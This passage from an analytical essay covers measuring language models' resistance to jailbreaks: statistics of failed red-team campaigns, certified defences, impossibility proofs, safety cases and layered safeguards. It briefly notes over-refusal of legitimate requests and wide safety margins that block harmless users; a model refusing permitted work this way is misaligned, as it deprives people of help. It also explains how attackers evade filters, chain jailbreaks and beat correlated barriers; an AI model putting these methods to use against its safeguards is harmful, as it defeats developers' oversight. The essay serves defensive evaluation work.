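How much one failed campaign proves depends on two success rates. Let q₁ be the probability that the campaign finds a jailbreak in an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it finds one in an acceptable model. After n independent campaigns have all failed, the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

As with a clean run on a fixed test set, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by a ratio, here the chance that the campaign fails against an unsafe model divided by the chance that it fails against a safe one. If Kaur's imagined campaign succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against safe ones, one failure lowers the probability that the model is unsafe to 10% for a reader who starts at even odds. If the rates are 90% and 85%, the probability falls only to 40%.

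| Success against unsafe models | Success against acceptable models | Failed campaigns | Odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 9 |
| 90% | 10% | 2 | 81 |
| 90% | 85% | 1 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 7.6 |
| 90% | 90% | Any number | 1 |
| 30% | 1% | 1 | 1.4 |
| 99% | 90% | 1 | 10 |

Five failures of the campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones are weaker evidence that a model is acceptable than one failure of the campaign with rates of 90% and 10%. The campaign that succeeds against only 30% of unsafe models usually fails even when a model is unsafe, so its failure is weak evidence. A campaign can be informative even if it succeeds against most acceptable models. The one in the last row breaks almost everything, but its failure is still strong evidence because failures are ten times as common against acceptable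 models as against unsafe ones.

AISI has broken every system whose safeguards it has tested. A failure would therefore be remarkable, but nobody could say exactly how much it proved. With no past failures to compare, there is no way to tell whether AISI would fail more often against well-defended models than against poorly defended ones.

The Astra result is hard to weigh for a similar reason. If the four campaigns were independent, four failures would lower the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of about 6,600 if each campaign had Kaur's better pair of success rates, but only by a factor of 5 if each had the worse pair. OpenAI does not publish either rate. The campaigns were also not fully independent, because OpenAI designed the access, criteria and feedback for all four organisations. The closest comparison is the GPT-5.6 launch, when four private organisations did report findings,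 but OpenAI has since changed the criteria.

OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Its searchers had an advantage over outsiders because they could read the model's reasoning and the internal policies. Even so, the jailbreaks show that Astra had weaknesses, and that the outside campaigns either missed them or found nothing serious enough to count. OpenAI's account of this jailbreak testing doesn't mention a round by AISI, whose attacks had succeeded every time on GPT-5.6.

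### Finding out how good the attackers are

To estimate q₁, the same team has to attack a model known to be unsafe, which Kaur calls a positive control. Any team will succeed against a model with no safeguards, so success there is little evidence of the team's skill at finding hidden weaknesses. A safeguarded model with a known flaw would be a better control, provided that nobody tells the testers about the flaw.

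Good controls require testing a team on many unsafe models. A team would have to break 29 out of 29 unsafe models to show with 95% confidence that it breaks at least 90% of such models. That may be practical for an automated attacker, but hardly for experts who spend days on each model.

The rate against acceptable models, q₀, is even harder to measure, because a developer must first establish that some models are acceptable. Kaur therefore uses an upper bound. If a developer can show that q₀ is at most 50%, and q₁ is 90%, one failed campaign lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of at least 5.

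The target model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave more carefully while experts attack it. If the control model does not do the same, the team's success rate against the control overstates how likely the team was to break the target.

Times can help to define the two kinds of model. Suppose a developer calls a model unsafe if experts need 10 hours on average to jailbreak it, and acceptable if they need 100. With a constant chance of success per hour, the likelihood ratio after T hours without a jailbreak is

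$$\Lambda_0 = e^{-T/10 + T/100} = e^{-0.09T}$$

Three hours of failed attacks lower the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of only 1.3, while 30 hours lower them by a factor of 15. A developer who reports that "experts found no jailbreak" without saying how many hours they spent has left out most of the information.

### What does the attacker gain?

A jailbreak also has to produce something useful. Souly and colleagues, who made StrongREJECT, found that many jailbreaks reported as successful produced vague or useless answers, and that getting past a model's refusals often made the model less capable. Measuring effort only up to the first answer that isn't a refusal may therefore greatly underestimate the effort an attacker needs to get a useful one.

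AISI similarly says of its own times that compliance may not indicate risk, because it doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio had noted in an earlier assessment of Sol that the answers the model did give varied substantially in risk.

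OpenAI tested its best automated jailbreak for GPT-5.6 on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, against 83.6% for the model without the jailbreak. The jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability, so developers can't count on jailbreaks to make a model less capable. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model's completion rate fell to 10.0%, and further fixes brought it to zero, though that result applies only to this attack.

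### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic has published an early draft of a scale for grading jailbreaks in cybersecurity, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
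- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the method into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the method.

The scores add up to one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is automatically rated CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it, for instance, if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a grave flaw in widely used software.

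Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. Every scanner now detects it, so the same jailbreak would score zero. This is sensible, but it means a jailbreak can become less severe because a competitor releases an equally capable model with poor safeguards, even though the public is no safer.

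The scale also measures capability gain mostly by how much a jailbreak speeds up experts. But OpenAI's threat model for GPT-5.6 includes moderately skilled people who attack large numbers of poorly protected targets. A jailbreak that helped only these people could score low on capability gain and still cause a lot of damage.

Discoverability is the axis closest to AISI's measure of effort in hours. A public method gets the full score, and a method gets zero if it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted tester keeps it confidential. Read literally, this means a jailbreak that AISI found in six hours and reported privately gets zero, as does one that took months, although another attacker could find the first far sooner.

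Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, already uses the scale's terms, reporting no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". This is more informative than a refusal rate because it concerns what an attacker could gain. However, a jailbreak one level down, at CJS-3, could still exist, and the strength of this evidence depends on how hard capable people searched for jailbreaks.

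## Can resistance to every attack be proved?

However long testers search for a jailbreak, they may miss one that somebody else will find. A mathematical proof could in principle rule out even the attacks nobody has thought of. It would need a precise set of attacks, a precise definition of a harmful outcome, and an argument that covers every member of the set. If S(x) is the set of all prompts an attacker could make from a request x, and h is the harm indicator as before, the claim to prove is

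$$h(x') = 0 \quad \text{for every } x' \in S(x)$$

For image classifiers, a natural choice for S is all images whose pixels differ only slightly from the original, because a person would see the same picture. Language has no obvious equivalent, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request and a complete rewording can preserve it. Published proofs therefore mostly use sets that are easy to define, such as all prompts made by adding or changing a few tokens.

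### Erase-and-check, step by step

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, built a defence against attackers who add a string of tokens, often gibberish, to a harmful request. It uses a classifier called a safety filter. The developer chooses a maximum length for the added string, say 20 tokens. The defence runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, its last two, and so on up to its last 20. If the filter flags any of these 21 versions, the defence blocks the prompt.

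Suppose an attacker adds six tokens to the end of a request P. The version with six tokens erased is P itself, so if the filter flags P, the defence blocks the attack, whatever the six tokens were. The same argument works for any ending α of up to d tokens. If F(P) is 1 when the filter flags P, and E(P) is 1 when the whole defence blocks it, then on average over any set of harmful requests,

$$\mathbb{E}[E(P+\alpha)] \ge \mathbb{E}[F(P)] \quad \text{whenever } |\alpha| \le d$$

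A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ possible endings of 20 tokens, far too many for any red team to try. This short proof covers all of them, including those that future attack programs will find.

The number of checks rises steeply if the attacker can add tokens anywhere other than the end of the prompt. Suppose an attacker adds 20 tokens to a 16-token request, about the average length in AdvBench. If the added tokens are all at the end, the defence has to check 20 shortened versions. If they form one block anywhere in the prompt, it has to check 530. If they can be scattered, it has to try erasing about 55 billion combinations of tokens. Kumar and colleagues needed 28 seconds per prompt to guard against six scattered tokens, even with a small, fast filter.

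More checks also mean more false alarms. Erasing the last few words of "How do I kill a process on my laptop?" can leave "How do I kill", which a filter may flag as harmful. Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem by training the small filter on shortened versions of safe prompts. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the defence passed about 98% of safe prompts with that filter and 97% with Llama 2. These rates were measured in tests and aren't guaranteed, because the theorem doesn't cover safe prompts.

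The guarantee doesn't cover an ending longer than d or any change to the request itself. If an attacker translates the request or rewrites it as scholastic theology, the original wording is no longer in the prompt, so erasing tokens can't recover it. Kumar and colleagues leave such changes to future work.

### The filter's error rate comes back

The guarantee applies only to requests that the filter flags in their plain form. Suppose the filter flags 92 of 100 harmful requests. The defence will block those 92 whatever short ending an attacker adds, so its "certified accuracy" is 92%. It guarantees nothing for the other eight, which may get through with no ending at all, and an attacker who is free to choose the request can pick one of them.

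Kumar and colleagues got their certified accuracy this way. Llama 2 flagged 92% of AdvBench's 520 requests, and the small filter flagged all 120 held out for testing. So the certificate depends on a detection rate on a fixed test set, with the usual limitations. Even if the 120 requests were independent, flagging all of them would only bound the filter's miss rate at 2.5%. They also closely resemble the 400 AdvBench requests that Kumar and colleagues used to train and tune the filter. If attackers reword their requests so that the filter recognizes only 40% of them, the certified accuracy on those requests is 40%.

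### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

Most newer certificates use randomized smoothing. The defence makes many copies of a prompt, randomly changes some tokens in each, and averages a detector's verdicts on the copies. An attacker who alters two tokens affects only the copies that keep at least one of them, which limits how far the average can fall. If the average for the original prompt is high enough, it must stay above the threshold for blocking after the attack.

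Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, applied this to GPT-4o, used as a safety detector on AdvBench requests. They could guarantee its verdict against changes to 2.02 tokens on average. For a detector based on Llama-3-8B, the figure was 6.41 tokens, but the guarantee covered only substitutions in a padded area at the end of the prompt.

Chen and colleagues also attacked smoothed defences with 20-token endings, and the defences still held on over 60% of the prompts. They don't trust that figure as a measure of robustness, because 20 tokens are enough to change what a request appears to mean. They think the randomness hampered the attack program without removing the weaknesses. The share of prompts on which a defence survives an attack is only an upper limit on its robustness, while a certificate gives a lower limit, and here the two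 are very far apart.

Some certificates depend on assumptions about the attacks. The guarantee for SmoothLLM, an earlier defence that randomly changes characters, assumed that every attack fails once a certain number of characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because attacks become less successful gradually as more characters change. It replaces the assumption with a probability fitted to two known kinds of attack. This is more realistic, but the fitted probability may not hold for a new kind of attack.

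Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, certify Llama-3 against attacks that change a limited number of tokens. They also report that the success rate of one family of automated attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, but this result was measured and is not part of the certificate.

Conversations are harder to certify because small risks accumulate. If a model has at least a 95% chance of staying safe in each turn, whatever the attacker does, its guaranteed chance of staying safe throughout falls to 60% over 10 turns and 36% over 20. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, sought a stronger guarantee for six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their formal guarantee covers edits of up to five characters per message,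 and they say it doesn't cover semantic attacks.

One of their improvements also looks doubtful. It replaces the worst-case chance of staying safe in a turn with the worst-case chance of staying safe and keeping most of the safety margin. The second chance can't be larger than the first, so by their own definitions the change can't give a better bound. Any gain must come from how they estimate the chance, which they do by sampling.

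Formal verification tries to analyse the network's calculations directly. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Red-Teaming* that this is difficult for language models because exact solvers take too long on deep networks, and faster methods that track upper and lower limits accumulate so much error from layer to layer that the final limits are useless. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that these techniques still work only on small networks, but predicts that they will be able to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters.

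Kezins and colleagues avoided the problem by verifying only the last layer of three classifiers, the largest based on Llama-3.1-8B. The earlier layers turn each prompt into a long list of numbers, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of them. The researchers drew a box around the lists from 10,000 known toxic prompts, giving each number a range. The lowest score in a box is easy to calculate, because each number can be set separately to whichever end of its range lowers the sum. In every version they tried, some point in the box scored low enough to count as harmless, although the Llama classifier had been right on 98.5% of 200 test prompts.

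Nobody can turn such a point back into a prompt, so it may not correspond to any real attack. Some of the toxic prompts used to draw the boxes did score as harmless, but an ordinary test on the same prompts would have revealed that. Kezins and colleagues also fitted a probability distribution to the toxic prompts and certified that the Llama classifier catches 80% of it. This is again an average-case rate over a distribution they chose.

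| Work | Largest model | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Llama 2 as a filter | Added tokens, up to a set length |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o as a detector | About two changed tokens on average |
| Cheng and colleagues | Llama-3 | A limited number of changed tokens |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Up to five character edits per message, over as many as 20 turns |
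| Kezins and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B classifier, last layer only | Points near known toxic prompts; no box passed |

The models in the table are old, but a bigger limitation is that each guarantee covers only a small set of attacks, and none covers free rewording of the request.

### Can a long enough prompt bring out any behaviour?

Other researchers have tried to prove that complete resistance is impossible. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model's output as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved one P₊:

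$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

Safety training makes α small but, they assume, not zero. A prompt full of sentences that are typical of P₋ and unusual for P₊ shifts the mixture towards P₋. Let β be the least amount by which each such sentence raises the logarithm of the odds, on average. After n sentences, the odds in favour of the bad component are then roughly

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,e^{\beta n}$$

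For Llama models and behaviours such as disagreeableness, Wolf and colleagues estimate that log(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20. At the low end of both ranges, the bad component starts with a weight α of about one in 66 million. Four sentences raise its weight to 88%, and a fifth raises it to 99.9%. If α were a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only one or two more sentences.

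They tested this on Llama 2 13B chat by training a copy to be disagreeable, then prompting the original model with text the copy had written. The original turned disagreeable after a few sentences, roughly as predicted, which is decent evidence for the mechanism. But the copy was only a stand-in for the real bad component, which nobody knows how to extract, and being disagreeable is much easier than giving correct instructions for a weapon.

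The theorem assumes that the bad component stays bad after any prompt and remains distinguishable from the good one however long the text gets. Without these conditions, a behaviour can have a non-zero probability without any prompt being able to bring it out reliably, although the result is often summarized as saying that some prompt always can. For example, the "scattered" model described earlier fails once in a thousand times whatever the prompt, so no prompt can raise its harm rate. Whether real models resemble the mixture closely enough for the theorem to apply is an empirical question. The theorem also covers only the model itself, so a separate classifier could still block the prompt or the answer.

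### Can a cheap filter catch every harmful prompt?

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a limit on filters that screen a model's prompts. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computing time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. The attacker encrypts a harmful request so that solving a puzzle reveals the key, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the random word choices of an innocent-looking text. A model with enough computing time can solve the puzzle and carry out the request, but a much faster filter can't tell the text from an ordinary prompt.

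The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers widely believe but haven't proved. It also assumes that the filter is much faster than the model, which is realistic, since a filter that needed as much computation as the model would be impractical. The model is less realistic. Ball and colleagues construct it specially to look for hidden puzzles and obey their contents, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. The theorem therefore rules out a fast prompt filter that is guaranteed to work for every possible model, but not one that works well for a particular model.

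A filter that reads the answer could still catch a weapon recipe written in plain words, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filtering is trivial when harm is easy to spot. Their second theorem, about output filters, concerns answers whose harmfulness is itself hard to recognize, such as a business plan with a subtly discriminatory effect. Their results also concern filters outside the model. A probe that reads the model's internal activity, like the one in Claude Fable 5, can use computation the model has already done.

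### A broader claim with a weaker proof

NIST, the US standards agency, announced in June 2026 that one of its scientists had proved that "no finite set of guardrails" is universally robust against adversarial prompts. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

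The proof doesn't support so broad a claim. Vassilev shows that it is impossible to prove that every program that outputs a certain prompt is longer than a given length. A guardrail can block the prompt without such a proof. A rule that blocks every prompt would be useless, but it is finite and stops every attack. Any valid impossibility result must therefore include a condition on usefulness, such as Ball and colleagues' requirement that their filter let innocent prompts through. NIST's advice to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails and limit the damage when an attack succeeds doesn't depend on the theorem and is still sensible.

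### Where proof can replace testing

Proof is most useful today when it covers something outside the language model. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which separate software decides which actions the model may take, and nothing the model writes can change that decision. This guarantee held against every adaptive attack tried. A bank could use such software to guarantee that a chatbot never transfers money without a customer's approval. The system's defence against planted instructions works inside the model's pipeline. It stopped 94% of a fixed set of attacks, but according to the paper, the effectiveness of such a defence can only be measured, not guaranteed.

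This doesn't help when the attacker is the user and the harm is the text itself. For that kind of misuse, a certificate can replace tests of particular small changes, such as trying thousands of gibberish endings on a request the filter already detects. The developer still has to test whether the filter detects the request when somebody rewords it.

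## Can a model be shown safe enough to release if some attack will succeed?

No proof covers every way of rewording a harmful request, and skilled testers usually find an attack that works. Anthropic and OpenAI accept this but argue that a model can still be safe enough to release if misuse is so slow, costly and likely to be noticed that hardly anyone would manage to do serious harm. Anthropic, for example, said it aimed to make any jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to monitor use closely enough to shut down attacks that worked.

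This kind of structured, evidence-backed argument is called a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds for misuse risks. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the skill to give dangerous help. In a control case, the developer concedes that the model has the skill and argues that safeguards keep attackers from using it. Refusal rates matter only to a control case, where they are one piece of evidence among many.

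### The links between an attacker and the harm

The five steps in the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* show what a control case must contain. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, then lists the safeguards. Some affect what the model will do, some keep attackers from getting access, and others keep the rest effective over time. Next, the developer gathers evidence, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. Results on existing test sets count as evidence, as do red teaming and automated attacks. The institute wants outsiders to gather some of the evidence or at least check it.

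Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through these steps for an imaginary developer. Their argument runs from the attacker to the harm:

| Link | What the developer must show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Who would try, how often, and with what skill and money | Expert threat assessments |
| Help | How much the model would add without safeguards | Tests of dangerous capabilities |
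| Obstacles | How much time the safeguards cost an attacker | Red teaming and tests of account bans |
| Giving up | How many attackers would run out of patience | Expert estimates of the time attackers will invest |
| Repair | That the developer closes new gaps before they lead to harm | Continuous red teaming and a deadline for fixes |
| Harm | That the expected harm stays below a stated limit | A calculation that combines the rest |

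An ordinary refusal rate is evidence only about the obstacles an attacker faces, and it doesn't measure how long they take to overcome. It also can't make up for a weakness elsewhere in the safety argument. If the developer plans for lone amateurs and a well-funded group attacks, good results against amateurs are little evidence that the model is safe enough to release.

### How red-team hours become an estimate of risk

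The attacker in this example is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the project. Experts write a set of requests that such a person would need answered. The set is fixed, as in a refusal test, but the red team may reword the requests, split them up or buy a jailbreak on the black market. A grader scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards). Each red-team member's results form a curve showing how many requests they got answered in a given time spent evading the safeguards.

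Account bans would interrupt this work, so the developer measures the delay they cause separately. Testers keep their accounts, but whenever the system would have banned them, the developer adds the time another team needed to get a new account.

Clymer and colleagues then convert the time into risk. Let Q be the number of requests a novice makes per day and E(r) the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. If p_pre(t) is the chance of success after t days with an unprotected model, the chance p_post with safeguards satisfies

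$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

In other words, the attacker makes the same progress but later. Some will give up before they get there. If f(t) is the distribution of the time attackers will invest, a the number of attempts per year and D the damage from a success, the annual risk is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

The developer calculates this with the protected model and again without any model. The difference, called uplift, is the risk that the release adds.

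Suppose a project needs 200 answers, attackers get ten a day, and everyone who completes the project succeeds. Suppose also that how long attackers will keep trying follows an exponential distribution with an average of 30 days.

| Situation | Days needed | Attackers who finish | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 150 | 0.7% | – |
| Model without safeguards | 20 | 51% | 51 points |
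| Safeguards cost half a day per answer | 120 | 1.8% | 1.2 points |
| A universal jailbreak takes five days to find and keeps working | 25 | 43% | 43 points |

Five days is far longer than the UK AI Security Institute's experts needed for the systems described earlier, but it barely protects anyone here, because the attacker has to spend those five days only once. Safeguards deter a long project when the attacker has to keep working to get past them.

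The estimate depends on its inputs, many of which are expert guesses. With safeguards that add half a day of work per answer, the uplift would rise from 1.2 to 5.3 percentage points if attackers were prepared to spend 60 days on average instead of 30. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and say that some of its assumptions are false but can be made cautious. Overly cautious assumptions, however, would give developers frequent warnings about models that are actually safe.

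The red team also has to be better than the attackers it stands in for. Clymer and colleagues propose paying testers for success, dropping contractors who do much worse than their peers, and excluding anyone who owns shares in the company.

### How OpenAI argued for GPT-5.6

OpenAI used a similar chain when it released GPT-5.6 in July 2026. It argues publicly that severe harm takes many successful steps and that its safeguards place barriers throughout. Like Anthropic, it therefore worries more about a universal jailbreak than a single lapse. In cybersecurity, serious help takes dozens to hundreds of turns. OpenAI argues that if each turn needs its own jailbreak, the effort required of the attacker rises exponentially.

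Whether a model can be shown safe enough to release if some attack will succeed depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Suppose an attack takes 20 turns, and each attempt at a turn has a 50% chance of succeeding. On average, an attacker who must start again after every failure needs about 2.1 million attempts, while one who can retry the failed turn needs 40. The number of attempts grows exponentially with the number of turns only if a failure destroys the earlier work, as a well-timed account ban might. A universal jailbreak removes most of the effort in either case.

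Confidence rested more on added safeguards than on the model's trained refusals. On OpenAI's test of severe biological requests, the share of safe answers fell from 95.8% for GPT-5.5 to 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family. OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while another system checks it. It reported that its cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before. On a set of difficult examples, its monitoring caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases.

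If the monitor's misses were independent, an attacker would get five such cyber requests in a row past it about once in 3,600 tries. If a wording that works once works every time, the attacker would succeed about once in five tries. Needing many steps therefore hinders an attacker much less when the same wording works for all of them.

OpenAI's public argument has the same overall structure as Clymer and colleagues' argument, but it includes no numerical limit on expected harm and no estimate of how many people will try or when they will give up. OpenAI concludes that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A more detailed internal report informed that decision, and OpenAI withheld some of the details because they could help attackers. Outsiders can therefore check several steps in the argument but can't recalculate the risk.

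### Three barriers, and one attack that beats two

Using several safeguards so that one catches what another misses is called defence in depth. Suppose the model fails to refuse 10% of harmful prompts, a classifier misses 5%, and account monitoring fails to stop 20% of attackers in time. If these failures are independent, the chance of getting past all three barriers is

$$0.10 \times 0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.001$$

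or one in 1,000, which is far better than any of the barriers achieves alone.

Now suppose that 4% of the prompts use a disguise that always beats both the model's refusals and the classifier. To keep the overall failure rates at 10% and 5%, the model must fail on 6.25% of the other prompts and the classifier on about 1.04%. If those remaining failures are independent, the chance of getting past everything becomes

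$$\left(0.04 + 0.96 \times 0.0625 \times 0.0104\right) \times 0.20 \approx 0.008$$

That is eight times as high, although testing each barrier separately would give the same results as before. An attacker who knows about the disguise will use it every time and only has to beat the account monitoring, so the chance of success is 20%.

Developers can try to keep the barriers from sharing weaknesses. OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". This is sensible, but the barriers still share parts. Several kinds of classifier pass suspicious conversations to the same "safety reasoner", a model that decides whether to block the answer. A prompt that gets past this reasoner can succeed even if every classifier has flagged it. OpenAI also uses its monitoring to decide which accounts to investigate, so an attack the monitoring misses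 may not lead to a ban either.

The safest check is to attack the whole system and count only the attacks that get through all of it. The main test that Clymer and colleagues propose does this. Their proposal handles bans separately but still records which of the testers' attacks would have triggered one.

Multiplying failure rates from ordinary tests also gives too low a result when attackers choose the prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol gave safe answers to 94.3% of the plain severe-biology requests, but OpenAI later reported that it resisted only 10.3% of a set of jailbreak prompts in the same field. Like OpenAI's cyber jailbreaks, these prompts were unusually hard for older models to resist. Still, replacing a 5.7% failure rate with 89.7% makes the product of the three barriers' failure rates 16 times as large, even if the barriers are fully independent.

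### Where a refusal rate belongs

Refusal rates are good evidence about casual misuse by people who ask once, in plain words, and give up if the model declines. When harms add up over many such people, the relevant measure is the average. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi cares little that a determined user can extract hateful statements from a model, provided such output is rare in practice. OpenAI forecast from a simulated deployment that about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy.

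A fixed set is also right for regression testing, which checks that an old failure hasn't come back. The developer wants to know whether particular known attacks still work, and the test runs those attacks. When OpenAI reran its old jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra, it found no material regressions.

The third use is comparing versions. GPT-6 Astra resisted 98.2% of the severe-biology jailbreaks, compared with 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Although the prompts were unfair to the older model, this is strong evidence that training closed many known gaps.

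Such comparisons also need to include how often each model refuses harmless requests. GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest model in that family, resisted 87.5% of the cyber jailbreaks, compared with 79.8% for the more capable GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a tendency to refuse more requests of all kinds, including legitimate ones.

### Repairing the system after somebody breaks it

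A control case depends heavily on whether the developer notices and blocks jailbreaks. In the invented project above, an attacker who spent five days finding a universal jailbreak could finish in 25 days. Suppose instead that the developer notices each jailbreak and blocks it within a day. Each one then yields ten answers, so the attacker needs 20 jailbreaks, and the project takes 120 days. The share of attackers who finish falls from 43% to 1.8%. If the developer never notices the jailbreaks, the share stays at 43%.

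Jailbreaks are hardest to detect when attackers keep their methods private. Clymer and colleagues suggest learning about jailbreaks from flagged answers, internet posts, a bounty program and black markets. Anthropic began keeping customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to investigate attacks, although it says this caused real problems with customers. It later announced round-the-clock monitoring of the channels where people report jailbreaks, but reports help only if the attacker shares the method or someone else finds it too.

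A repair may also block one wording of a jailbreak but miss others. To test for this, Clymer and colleagues would make several variations of each jailbreak found and give each variation to a different tester. The testers' progress would show how much time the repair adds to an attack.

Clymer and colleagues also simulate the worst case, in which the safeguards suddenly stop working. With their example settings, risk takes three months to cross the limit, because novices need a long time to finish a project. A developer who promises to fix the problem or restrict access within one month therefore has time to spare. If a jailbreak let someone cause the harm in a few days, one month would be much too long. They leave such fast harms as an open problem, and say this kind of safety case is hard to make when a few answers are enough to cause harm.

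None of this works for copies of a model that people have downloaded. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. It refused 100% of direct harmful requests about terrorism, cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Three simple attacks then succeeded 98–100% of the time in every field:

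| What the attacker could control | Effort | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| User's message only | About 15 minutes, using a public jailbreak | 100% |
| User's message and system message | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Both messages and the start of the model's reply | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. The public jailbreak had been written for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and worked without changes. A basic regression test would have caught it before release.

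Struppek and colleagues ran the attacks through DeepSeek's own online service. The company could still add filters there or block the jailbreak, but it can't change downloaded copies or ban their users. A developer who releases weights needs a different argument for safety, such as evidence that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge. Clymer and colleagues mention leaving such material out of the training data, though they doubt this will always work because much of the knowledge also has harmless uses. The developer could also argue that wide access will strengthen society's defences more than it helps attackers.

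### How much failure should a release standard allow?

The US government's order against Fable 5, described earlier, turned this question into a public dispute. Anthropic objected to recalling a widely used product over one narrow jailbreak. It said that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic is right about that if, as it says, every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks. It also supports giving governments the power to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law.

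For some harms, however, even a rare success is too many. Suppose a successful attack would kill a million people, and society will accept an expected 100 deaths a year from this risk. The annual probability of a successful attack must then stay below one in 10,000. If 20 people make a serious attempt each year, each attempt must have less than a one-in-200,000 chance of success. By the rule of three, testers would need about 600,000 independent attempts without a success to show this directly. No red team can do that, so the claim that the model is safe enough would have to rest on assumptions about the attackers and on how well the barriers work together.

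Anthropic's own *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) supports this worry. It says that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help that they could not find anywhere else, and that misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". A narrow jailbreak that supplied one crucial missing step could be a good reason to withdraw a model, even if every competitor had to meet the same standard. A rule isn't necessarily wrong just because it would stop releases.

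The jailbreak in dispute gave attackers very little, as described earlier. But Anthropic defended the release partly by saying that the safeguards made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already on the market. That comparison supports releasing Fable 5 only if the risks from those models are acceptable. Uplift has a similar weakness, because it measures only what one release adds to the existing risk. Each release in a long series could stay below the limit while the total risk keeps rising.

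GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* reports that developers have no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective. It recommends shared tests that also count false alarms, and a separate assessment for each major way of offering a model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

### What a wide safety margin costs

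A developer can make it harder for harmful requests to get through by also blocking many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Because attackers are rare, a wide margin blocks far more harmless requests than malicious ones. If one biology request in 10,000 is malicious and the classifier blocks 5% of the harmless ones, it blocks about 500 harmless requests for every malicious one sent.

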